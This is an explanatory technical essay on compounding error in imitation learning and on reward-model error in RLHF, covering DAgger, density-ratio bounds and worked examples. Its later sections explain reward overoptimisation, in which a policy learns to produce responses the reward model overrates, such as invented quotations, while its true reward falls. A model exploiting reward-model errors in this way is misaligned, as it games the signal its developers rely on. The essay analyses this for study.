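# Reward-model error in on-policy reinforcement learning: does the distribution shift move from the policy to the reward model?

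## What is compounding error, and how does on-policy training remove it?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning both train a policy to make a series of decisions. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy an expert. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to favour actions that scored well. Compounding error is a weakness of policies that learn by copying. One small mistake puts the policy in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where another mistake is more likely, and the total error grows faster than the length of the task. The usual remedy is on-policy training, which trains the policy on the situations its own actions lead to. When the policy is a language model, though, the score in reinforcement learning often comes from a reward model, a second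 neural network fitted to human judgements. The reward model is also trained on a limited range of examples, so on-policy training may move the problem from the policy to the reward model.

### Copying an expert driver

Behavioural cloning can be used to train a car to steer by camera. An engineer records an expert driver and fits a network to predict the expert's steering angle from each camera image, much as one would fit an image classifier. The image is the state, the angle is the action, and the number of steering decisions in one drive is the horizon, T. Because the expert drives well, nearly all the recorded images show the middle of the lane. When the network steers, a slight error carries the car towards the edge of the road, where the view hardly resembles anything in the recordings. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), lecture notes from a course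 by the roboticist Drew Bagnell, uses this example and explains that a network trained only on centred driving has not learned to correct the drift, so the car may leave the track.

Every policy has its own state distribution, the mix of states it visits when it runs. Cloning trains the network on the expert's distribution, but the network then runs on its own. This is called covariate shift. The correct steering angle for any given image stays the same, but the distribution of images changes. Writing text has the same structure. The state is the prompt plus the words so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an odd sentence near the start becomes part of the input for everything after it.

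Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over T decisions, with π* for the expert. Let ε be the rate at which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the expert's own states. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square comes from the case where a learner cannot recover and loses 1 on every remaining decision after its first wrong action. If it errs with probability ε at each step, and an error at step t ruins the T − t steps that follow, the expected loss is about εT(T − 1)/2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is roughly 5. The bound gives 10, and a learner can lose that much if its errors are concentrated at the start. For example, a one-in-ten chance of going wrong on the first decision, with perfect agreement afterwards,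 still gives an average error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred decisions. One drive in ten then has a loss of 100, so the average loss is 10.

If each mistake had added only one unit of loss, the same policy would have lost Tε = 0.1. So a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time might lose 0.1 units per drive or 10, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on the expert's recordings. On a drive twice as long, with the same ε, the two figures become 0.2 and 40.

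### DAgger

The obvious thing to do is to collect the expert's advice where the learner actually goes. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already had a version of this, which trains a separate policy for every time step, each on the states that the earlier ones lead to. For a long task that means a great many policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced it with an algorithm for training a single policy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It goes in rounds:

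1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. (In the first round the expert usually drives.)
2. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
3. Add these state-action pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning, and start again.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, because the first policies make so many mistakes that they reach states no later policy will visit. In the car example, the collection gradually fills with views from near the edge of the road, each labeled with the expert's action of steering back. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

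Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The square has gone, and u and ε_N now carry the weight.

The recovery constant u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. A misstep in the field adds almost nothing to the total cost, so u is small. A misstep on the ridge may be one that even the expert couldn't repair. In that case u can be as large as T, which brings uTε back to T²ε, and DAgger gives no protection against such mistakes.

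The factor u enters only once per step because the proof compares drives that differ in who makes one decision. In one drive, the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one decision earlier. Their expected costs therefore differ by at most u times the chance that learner and expert disagree at that point. Adding up these differences over all T steps shows that the gap between an all-expert drive and an all-learner drive is at most uT times the average disagreement on the learner's own states. The proof never needs to carry an error rate from one distribution to another, which is the step that introduced the extra factor of T.

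The remaining step is to show that disagreement is low on the learner's own states, which is difficult because those states change every time the policy does. Ross and colleagues used online learning theory for this step. A no-regret learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, even if an adversary picks the data. Retraining on all the data collected so far is no-regret under suitable conditions on the loss, so some policy in the sequence does about as well on the states it visits as the best single policy would have done over all N rounds. The error of that best single policy is ε_N.

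ε_N need not equal the ε of cloning. The pooled states include many that no competent driver would reach, and a small network may fit them badly. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 therefore assumes that u is 1 and that ε_N is also 0.001, and it leaves out the constant term, which at T = 100 could easily be bigger than 0.1 (more rounds shrink it). What survives these caveats is the rate of growth.

DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert the same weight, so it might settle on a policy that rarely disagrees with the expert but performs badly. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road along a cliff. Once a car drives straight off the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate, because all that is left to do is go straight. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, interrupts the learner at a random moment, tries an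 action, hands control to the expert for the rest of the episode and scores the outcome. It is an early example of training a policy on scores instead of labels, although the scores still come from watching a real expert deal with the consequences.

### How much of this does cloning really need?

The T²ε bound takes ε as given and does not specify how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) observes that in the same example that proves the quadratic growth, a single expert trajectory is enough to learn the task perfectly.

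Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, redid the analysis by counting demonstrations. They consider cloning with the log loss, which penalises the policy by −log π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action a in state s, summed over all steps. This is also the loss that developers use to pretrain language models. With n expert trajectories, a finite set Π of candidate policies and a total reward per episode between 0 and R, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most

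8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If the maximum reward per step is one, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with the horizon T. In the older analysis of cloning, the loss grew quadratically with T.

The proof counts episodes instead of steps. Let p be the share of episodes in which the policy disagrees with the expert at least once. No episode can lose more than R, so the expected loss is at most Rp. The policy and a deterministic expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so p is the same on the expert's episodes as on the learner's, and covariate shift doesn't affect the bound. Because the log loss fits the distribution of whole episodes, the guarantee on p improves as 1/n however long the episodes are. In the hundred-step drive above, p was 0.1 and the loss was 10. With the same number of demonstrations, a 200-step drive has the same guarantee of p = 0.1, and the loss is 20. The earlier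 figure of 40 came from holding ε fixed while the drive got longer.

Three assumptions do the work:

- The set of candidate policies contains the expert (theorists call this realizability).
- The expert is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state.
- The policy shares its parameters across time steps, as a single network does, so that log |Π| doesn't grow with T.

Without parameter sharing, cloning's error again grows quadratically, and DAgger improves on it. When all three conditions hold, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which no algorithm, interactive or not, can get below a constant times T/n. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloning did no worse at longer horizons, but on a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length. They attribute this to the expert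 needing a more complicated network for longer strings, which means the candidate set must grow too.

Language models share parameters and train on the log loss, but the other two assumptions are doubtful for them. People do not write deterministically, and Foster and colleagues find that imitating a random expert can require a number of demonstrations that grows with T². Any set of candidate models is also unlikely to contain the true distribution of human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds that when none of the candidates matches the true distribution, next-token prediction can do worse than the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. Neither result does much to support on-policy training, however, because the T² requirement applies equally to interactive learners,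 and the barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues prove applies to any objective that adds up per-step losses, including those of online imitation algorithms.

Noise in the expert's policy is a better argument for on-policy training. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a reply to Foster and colleagues as its title suggests, studies a learner that sees only a corrupted version of that policy. Offline imitation then depends exponentially on the horizon, while online imitation depends on it polynomially in general and not at all in some cases. However, *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an exponential separation of this sort as holding for an on-policy algorithm when the corruption is known, which is a strong assumption.

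Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, but an interactive expert who labels one state at a time may give better results for the same labelling cost. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that requests one label per round. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one, their guarantee is better than the one for cloning as long as C is well below R/u. In a hundred-step task with u = 1, an interactive label can therefore cost many times as much as a recorded one. On simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

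Behavior cloning's error therefore does not always grow quadratically with the horizon T. The case for on-policy training is now limited to settings where the expert is noisy, where the expert can recover from a mistake with little added loss, or where the policy cannot represent the expert it copies. In that last setting, the benefit is an empirical question.

### DAgger with language models

A language-model agent works over many turns, reading files, running commands and editing code, and its input includes its whole history. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that covariate shift can therefore build up in the agent's earlier actions and written reasoning as well as in the state of the codebase. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters,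 to fix real software bugs, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was randomly chosen to act, and the teacher's probability of being chosen shrank as training went on. The teacher supplied the label at every turn, including those where the student acted.

On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from public code repositories, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3 per cent after DAgger-style training, compared with 22.9 per cent after plain cloning and 23.4 per cent with the strongest competing method. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8 per cent with DAgger, 23.4 with cloning and 26.2 with the strongest competitor. Each rate has a standard error of about two points, so neither lead over the strongest competitor would be strong evidence alone, though DAgger led with both models. To examine covariate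 shift more directly, Li and colleagues let each 4-billion-parameter student run by itself and measured how far its token probabilities diverged from the teacher's on the text it produced. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then gradually rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

The competing method in that comparison was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and a teacher model provides next-token probabilities at every position. The 2011 theorem assumes that the expert gives good answers wherever it is queried, but a neural-network teacher has seen only a limited range of text, and a struggling student can write things well outside it. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's guidance weakens along the student's text until, beyond some position, it is no longer useful.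 The student stops improving there, its uncorrected text moves further from what the teacher has seen, and the stretch of text with useful guidance may shrink as training proceeds.

### Learning from human comparisons

DAgger also needs someone who can produce the right action on request. For many language model tasks, such as explaining or summarizing, nobody can supply the ideal next word for thousands of half-finished and slightly strange texts. But people can read two finished responses and pick the better one, and the standard pipeline for learning from human comparisons relies on this ability.

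It starts with a policy that developers have cloned from demonstrations, the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x, this policy generates two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a person chooses between them. To turn many such choices into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y) and that

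P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A response with the same score as its rival has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt.

The reward model, r̂, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a language model, and they fit it by minimising −log P for the choices people made. This is the same log loss as before, with preferences in place of expert actions. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and there is plenty of data, r̂ approximates the true reward (up to that arbitrary constant) on responses like the ones people compared.

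Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. In each round the policy generates a fresh batch, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The second term is the KL penalty. For each response one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the current policy than under π_ref; the average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in nats, and β sets the price of each nat. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

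This training is fully on-policy. The policy learns from states that it reaches itself, which avoids the mismatch that hurt the cloned driver, but the correction comes from a different source than in DAgger. Li and colleagues put the methods in a common notation and show that in DAgger the teacher provides the action to learn from, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy provides its own actions and a scoring function weights them. Their bug-fixing agents got the score from running tests on the code, while the pipeline just described gets it from r̂. The no-regret argument might extend to a reward model that keeps receiving fresh human labels, but here people made their comparisons beforehand, on responses from π_ref. The states that the current policy visits, which DAgger's expert would label, instead get a score from a learned model that no person checks.

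## What must the reward model judge once the policy trains on its own samples?

At the start of reinforcement learning the policy is π_ref, and the reward model scores the same kind of response that people compared. Every update after that changes what the policy writes, while the reward model stays as it was. The case for saying that covariate shift has moved from the policy to the reward model rests on four claims:

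1. The policy trains on responses that it writes itself.
2. A learned reward model supplies the scores for those responses.
3. The comparisons behind that reward model involved different responses.
4. Low error on the compared responses does not guarantee low error on the policy's own.

### Stale samples, exact checkers and mixed data

The policy doesn't always train on its own samples. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often uses responses from a different and possibly out-of-date policy. Their training objective maintains its performance as the responses get older and also works on a fixed set of responses. A short delay makes little difference to the argument, because a slightly older policy has also moved away from π_ref. With a fixed set, the reward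 model scores only those responses, which may be close to what it was fitted to, but the policy is again learning from text it did not write, which was the original problem.

The scores need not come from a learned model either. A program can check a formal proof or run a piece of code. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties that a checker should have: its verdicts track the truth, running it takes far less work than producing an answer, and a policy that trains against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, checkers with all three exist today only in formal domains such as proofs, program execution and the rules of games, and the substitutes used elsewhere (human raters, reward models, language models acting as judges) lack the third. So the argument applies to summaries, advice and essays, where nobody has such a checker, but not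 to a policy that learns to prove theorems against a proof checker.

Reward models also tend to learn from more than the output of π_ref. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, observe that the best-performing reward models train on a fairly wide range of data, and that the human comparisons in a standard summarisation dataset cover responses from several policies. In their maze example, a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell, but a reward model only needs to see some routes that reach the exit ranked above routes that don't, so almost any data will help it recognise a good route. Wide data weakens the third claim, but people make their comparisons before the final policy exists, so nobody can check that the data includes what it will write.

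### Splitting the loss into three parts

The fourth claim is easiest to examine by measuring the learned policy, π̂, against a comparator, π_c, which can be any good policy that one would like to match. Write V(π) for the average true reward of a policy's responses, and V̂(π) for the average score that the reward model gives them. Adding and subtracting V̂ for both policies gives

V(π_c) − V(π̂) = [V(π_c) − V̂(π_c)] + [V̂(π_c) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

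- **Reward error on the comparator's samples** is the left-hand bracket. It is positive when the reward model underrates the comparator's responses.
- **Optimisation error under the learned reward** is the middle bracket. If π̂ has the highest learned reward of any policy, this is zero or negative. With a KL penalty it can be positive, but for an exact optimiser it is at most β · KL(π_c ‖ π_ref).
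- **Reward error on the learned policy's samples** is the right-hand bracket. It is positive when the reward model overrates what the policy writes.

Suppose the comparator's responses have a true reward of 5 and a learned reward of 4.5, while the learned policy's have a true reward of 4 and a learned reward of 6. The policy's true reward falls short of the comparator's by 1, which splits into 0.5 − 1.5 + 2. The reward model underrates the comparator by 0.5 and overrates the policy by 2, so its errors add 2.5 to the shortfall. Optimisation subtracts 1.5, because the policy's learned reward is that much higher than the comparator's.

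The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another would not change any predicted preference. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states that a learned reward can therefore, at best, match the true one up to some constant c(x) for each prompt x.

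The reward error on one policy's samples therefore has no fixed value. If the learned rewards in the example all rise by 10, the error on the comparator's samples goes from 0.5 to −9.5, and the error on the learned policy's samples goes from 2 to 12. Their sum is still 2.5, because both policies answer the same prompts, so the constant is subtracted from one error and added to the other. For this reason, Song and colleagues' proof uses pairs of responses, one from the comparator and one from the learned policy, and compares the learned reward difference within each pair to the true difference. The constant doesn't affect training either, because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. Choosing a constant for each prompt so that the learned and true rewards have the same average over π_ref's responses gives each error a fixed value.

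### From training error to error on new samples

Let ε be the average size of the reward model's error, |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)|, on responses from π_ref. A different policy π produces the same responses in different proportions. To get its average error, one multiplies the error on each response by π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the number of times likelier the response has become, and then averages over π_ref as before. If C(π) is the largest value of that density ratio, the average error under π is at most C(π) · ε. Applied to both policies, this gives

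V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ [C(π_c) + C(π̂)] · ε + optimisation error.

Suppose one response in a thousand from π_ref contains an invented quotation, and the reward model overrates those responses by 1 and scores everything else correctly. Its training error is 0.001. If half of the policy's responses come to contain invented quotations, the density ratio for them is 500 and the average error on the policy's samples is 0.5, which equals the bound of 500 × 0.001.

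A developer who tests the reward model on fresh responses from π_ref will measure 0.001 again and miss the problem. This helps explain why Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new data from the same source. Here the problem is that the comparisons contain little or no evidence about what would happen if the policy behaved differently.

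The largest ratio can overstate the shift, because it may belong to a response that the policy hardly ever produces. Huang and colleagues instead use the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error is at most the square root of the product of this coefficient and the mean squared training error. In the quotation example, the coefficient is about 250 and the mean squared error is 0.001, so this bound is also 0.5.

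A KL penalty limits the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, which is a much weaker constraint than limiting the ratio itself. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a divergence of κ nats can still raise the probability of a response by a factor of about exp(κ/π(y | x)). If the divergence is 0.1 nats and the response makes up 1 per cent of the policy's output, the factor is e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. The harm is modest because the response is still only 1 per cent of the output, but a small divergence doesn't by itself keep the policy among responses that the reward model has seen.

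Song and colleagues also show that if the learned scores lie between −B and B, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a divergence of at most 2B/β. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, a common setting, the bound is 40 nats. The density ratio is then finite and the guarantee formally holds, but its constant could be far too large to be useful.

### A precedent from robot control

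Control engineers faced this problem before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. To fly a helicopter automatically, they often learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the controls, and then compute a controller that does well according to the model. They write down the reward themselves and learn the dynamics. With a language model, the dynamics are already known, because the next state is the old text plus one token, but the reward has to be learned.

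Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the straightforward method, which they call Batch. It samples states and actions from some exploration distribution ν, fits the dynamics model that best predicts what happened next, and computes a controller π̂ for that model. If J is again the total cost, their theorem for any comparator π_c is

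J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) + ε_oc + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π_c) · H · ε_prd.

ε_oc is the amount by which π̂ falls short of the comparator under the learned model, and ε_prd is the model's average prediction error on samples from ν. H converts prediction error into cost. The two remaining quantities are density ratios, where c_π is the largest factor by which policy π over-represents any state and action relative to ν. Like the reward-model bound above, the theorem contains an optimisation error and a training error multiplied by one ratio for the comparator and another for the learned policy.

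Ross and Bagnell call the comparator's ratio inevitable, because no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. An engineer can reduce this ratio by collecting data near good behaviour, for instance from an expert pilot. They describe the learned policy's ratio, which measures the mismatch between training and use, as the major drawback of Batch. Nobody knows π̂ until the model is fitted, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover every policy the method might produce. A model can also underestimate costs where there are few data, which can lead the controller there.

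The safest choice of ν is then often to sample all states and actions equally, but the sum of the two ratios grows with the number of state-action pairs. This makes equal sampling impractical for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁹ responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If the data come from running a base policy instead, as when people compare responses from π_ref, the mismatch ratio can be arbitrarily large and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the base policy. Language models give every response a probability above zero, so the ratio is always finite, but it has no practical limit.

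The theorem is tight, meaning that Ross and Bagnell can construct problems where the two sides are equal. That rules out a better general bound in these terms, but it doesn't show how often real problems come close to the bound. Their experiments on a simulated helicopter give some idea. They collected data for Batch in three ways: from points scattered around the desired flight path, from an expert controller, and from the same controller with noise in its actions. Batch learned to hover well from only one of the three datasets, both with and without a delay in the controls.

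A guarantee that depends only on the comparator's ratio would be better. Huang and colleagues explain that methods with this property generally have to be pessimistic, lowering their estimate of a policy's value where the data leave it uncertain. Methods that simply maximise the learned reward usually need data that cover every policy they might choose.

### When more comparisons do not help

So far the training error ε has been a given. If it could be driven to zero with enough comparisons, even a ratio of 500 would do no harm, because 500 times zero is zero. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this won't generally work. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, a condition known as misspecification. Their argument then goes as follows:

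1. With unlimited comparisons from π_ref, fitting converges on the reward model that is best, within its class, for π_ref's responses.
2. After some updates, training the policy further calls for the reward model that is best for the current policy's responses.
3. On the current policy's responses, the reward model from step 1 cannot have a lower loss than the one from step 2, and the two generally agree only before the first update.
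4. Extra comparisons from π_ref therefore bring the reward model closer to the wrong target.

In statistics, an estimate is inconsistent if it does not approach the right answer as the data grow. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the reward model is inconsistent for every policy but the first, and that the direction in which it pushes the policy is generally inconsistent too. Even unlimited comparisons and training may therefore fail to produce the best policy.

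For example, suppose the true reward of a summary depends only on its length in words, ℓ, and equals ℓ(40 − ℓ)/100, which peaks at 20 words. The reward model can only assign a fixed number of points per word. If π_ref nearly always writes between 5 and 15 words, longer summaries are better throughout that range, so the reward model learns to give about 0.2 points per word and ranks almost every pair correctly. If the policy then lengthens its summaries from 10 words to 20, 30 and 40, the learned reward rises from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, while the true reward goes from 3 to 4, back to 3, and then to 0. The best rate for summaries of around 30 words would be about minus 0.2 points per word, which the reward model cannot learn from any number of comparisons between short summaries.

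Ackermann and colleagues show something similar with a task where each action is a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points well in the region where the initial policy sampled. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell, and the true reward rose and then fell.

A reward model with billions of parameters can represent far more than four hidden units can, but there is reason to expect misspecification at any size. Swamy and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry assumption is unreasonable when the comparisons come from many raters. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no scores can match all three majorities, so there is no true reward for the network to represent.

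This argument shows that the reward model is not the best available for the current policy, but the gap between it and the best one might be tiny. Ackermann and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap, and some terms in that bound remain even with unlimited data. The gap itself could still shrink to zero, since an upper bound only limits how large it can be.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, put a size on the effect for ordinary least-squares regression. Suppose the class of candidate functions, F, contains one that is within η of the truth at every input, and let C be the largest density ratio between the new inputs and the training inputs. After fitting to n examples, the mean squared error on the new inputs is at most of the order of

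C · η² + C · log |F| / n.

If the class can represent the truth, η is zero and only the second part remains. Fitting is then consistent under covariate shift, so the truth can be learned from the old distribution given enough data. In the summary example, a reward model that could represent a curve would eventually learn about the downturn from the few long summaries that π_ref writes. It might need a great deal of data, though, because the shift divides the effective sample size by C. With a ratio of 500, half a million examples give an effective sample size of only a thousand.

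If the class can't represent the truth, the first part doesn't vanish as n grows. With η = 0.01 and C = 500, the best function in the class is never off by more than 0.01, but least squares can pick one with a typical error of 0.22 on the new inputs. Amortila and colleagues prove this can happen with just two candidates. One has small errors spread evenly, while the other is perfect almost everywhere but badly wrong in a region with few training examples, and the second can have the lower training error.

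They also give a fitting rule that avoids multiplying η² by C. It compares each pair of candidates only on inputs where their predictions clearly differ, so a candidate can't offset a large error in one place with many tiny improvements elsewhere. The standard fitting method, not the data, therefore causes part of the amplification. But the rule requires a candidate that is close to the truth at every input. If the best candidate is only good on average over the training data, no method that picks from the class can avoid the amplification. These results are for regression on numerical labels, and it is not known whether the rule would work for a large reward model that learns from comparisons.

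### Judging may be easier than producing

All of this is reason to expect trouble from the reward model, but it doesn't show that the trouble would be worse than what the policy would have had without one. If a reward model handles unfamiliar responses much better than a policy handles unfamiliar states, moving the distribution shift from the policy to the reward model is worthwhile.

Swamy and colleagues make the best case for this. They begin by asking why fitting a reward model and then optimising it reliably works better in practice than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy straight from the comparisons. The difference is puzzling, since they also prove that, under idealised conditions, both methods lead to the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. Sampling from the policy also creates no new information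 about what people prefer.

They reproduced the difference on a task of summarising Reddit posts. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting checkpoint and optimiser. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of DPO alone, and the gap persisted as they varied the number of comparisons.

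Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A simple rule for judging can be learned from fewer comparisons, and optimisation then turns it into a policy. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also tried two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage of the two-stage method shrank to about one point at most. With ROUGE-L, a metric that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, the advantage disappeared. Judging ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summaries, and a model that knew them could write them out.

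Some theory also supports this view. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which uses a learned verifier to choose among the actions that a policy proposes, cites an earlier result about learning from n examples by experts who solve problems in different ways. The loss of a policy that imitates these experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while a verifier's error can shrink as 1/n. With a hundred times more data, the policy's loss would fall at most tenfold, while the verifier's error could fall a hundredfold.

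Swamy and colleagues provide some of the evidence about unfamiliar samples that the objection needs. They drew many summaries from policies whose output was not in the human comparisons, and used various reward models to select the best. The reward models that were more accurate on held-out human comparisons also selected better summaries. But these policies had only about one round of training, and Swamy and colleagues doubt that either policies or reward models generalise very well, given what is known about overoptimisation. They also say that the root cause of the difference is unclear.

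Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and the same data. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the response. An implicit one, as in DPO, uses the change in the probability that the model gives to the response, measured as a ratio. They found that an implicit model can learn to judge responses without learning to produce them, which complicates the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn both. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model told correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy on new examples, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit model, but it could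 not generate a single correct cycle.

The differences between explicit and implicit reward models depended on the kind of shift. Across six language models, explicit reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. It is hard to predict from these results how well a reward model will judge a policy's later output, which may differ from π_ref's in wording, content, or both.

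This kind of accuracy is also an average over pairs that a researcher chose. A reward model that ranks 99.3 per cent of pairs correctly still misranks seven in a thousand, and how those errors affect the policy depends on whether it learns to write responses like the ones in those pairs.

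## Why does optimisation find the reward model's errors?

In a passive shift, the inputs to a reward model change for reasons unrelated to its scores. For example, if a chat service for office workers opens to schoolchildren, the reward model will overrate some answers to their unfamiliar questions and underrate others. Reinforcement learning causes a selected shift, in which later inputs depend on the scores. It makes responses with high learned rewards more common, including those whose rewards are high because the reward model overrated them. The prompts needn't change for this to happen. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that optimising the policy is enough to produce responses unlike those in the training data.

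The density-ratio bounds cover both passive and selected shifts because they allow for the worst case. A passive shift would land mostly on overrated responses only by chance, but a selected shift moves towards them. For this reason, Ross and Bagnell thought the worst case was likely to occur in practice when engineers optimise a controller against a learned model.

### An example with two types of response

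Suppose the responses to a prompt come in two types. Type A has a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores it correctly. Type B has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The reference policy produces type B once in a thousand responses, so the average training error is 0.001.

The policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula. It gives each response a probability proportional to

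π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (its β is 1/β in our notation). In the example, the formula multiplies the odds of type B by exp(0.5/β), which is 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05.

| β | Share of type B | True reward | Learned reward | Divergence (nats) |
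|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 6.43 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the policy from slightly worse than the reference policy to nearly worthless. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because at β = 0.05 a divergence of 6.43 nats subtracts only 0.32, while the learned reward rises by 0.48. A developer who watches only the learned reward would see it improve steadily.

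Optimisation has the opposite effect on underrated responses. If a third type had a true reward of 1, a learned reward of 0 and the same starting probability as type B, optimising at β = 0.1 would cut its odds relative to type A by a factor of 148. The policy would almost stop producing these responses, even though they are the best available, so the error on them would rarely appear in its samples.

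For any single prompt, as 1/β increases, the true reward of the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and learned reward over that policy's responses. The covariance is positive if responses with higher learned reward tend to be better. In the example it is −0.25p(1 − p), where p is the share of type B, so it is negative from the start but tiny until type B becomes common. With the reward model that gave a fixed number of points per word, the covariance is positive while summaries are short and becomes negative once most of them run past 20 words. Accuracy on the reference policy's responses gives some information about the covariance at the start of training but very little about it later.

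### What the search can reach

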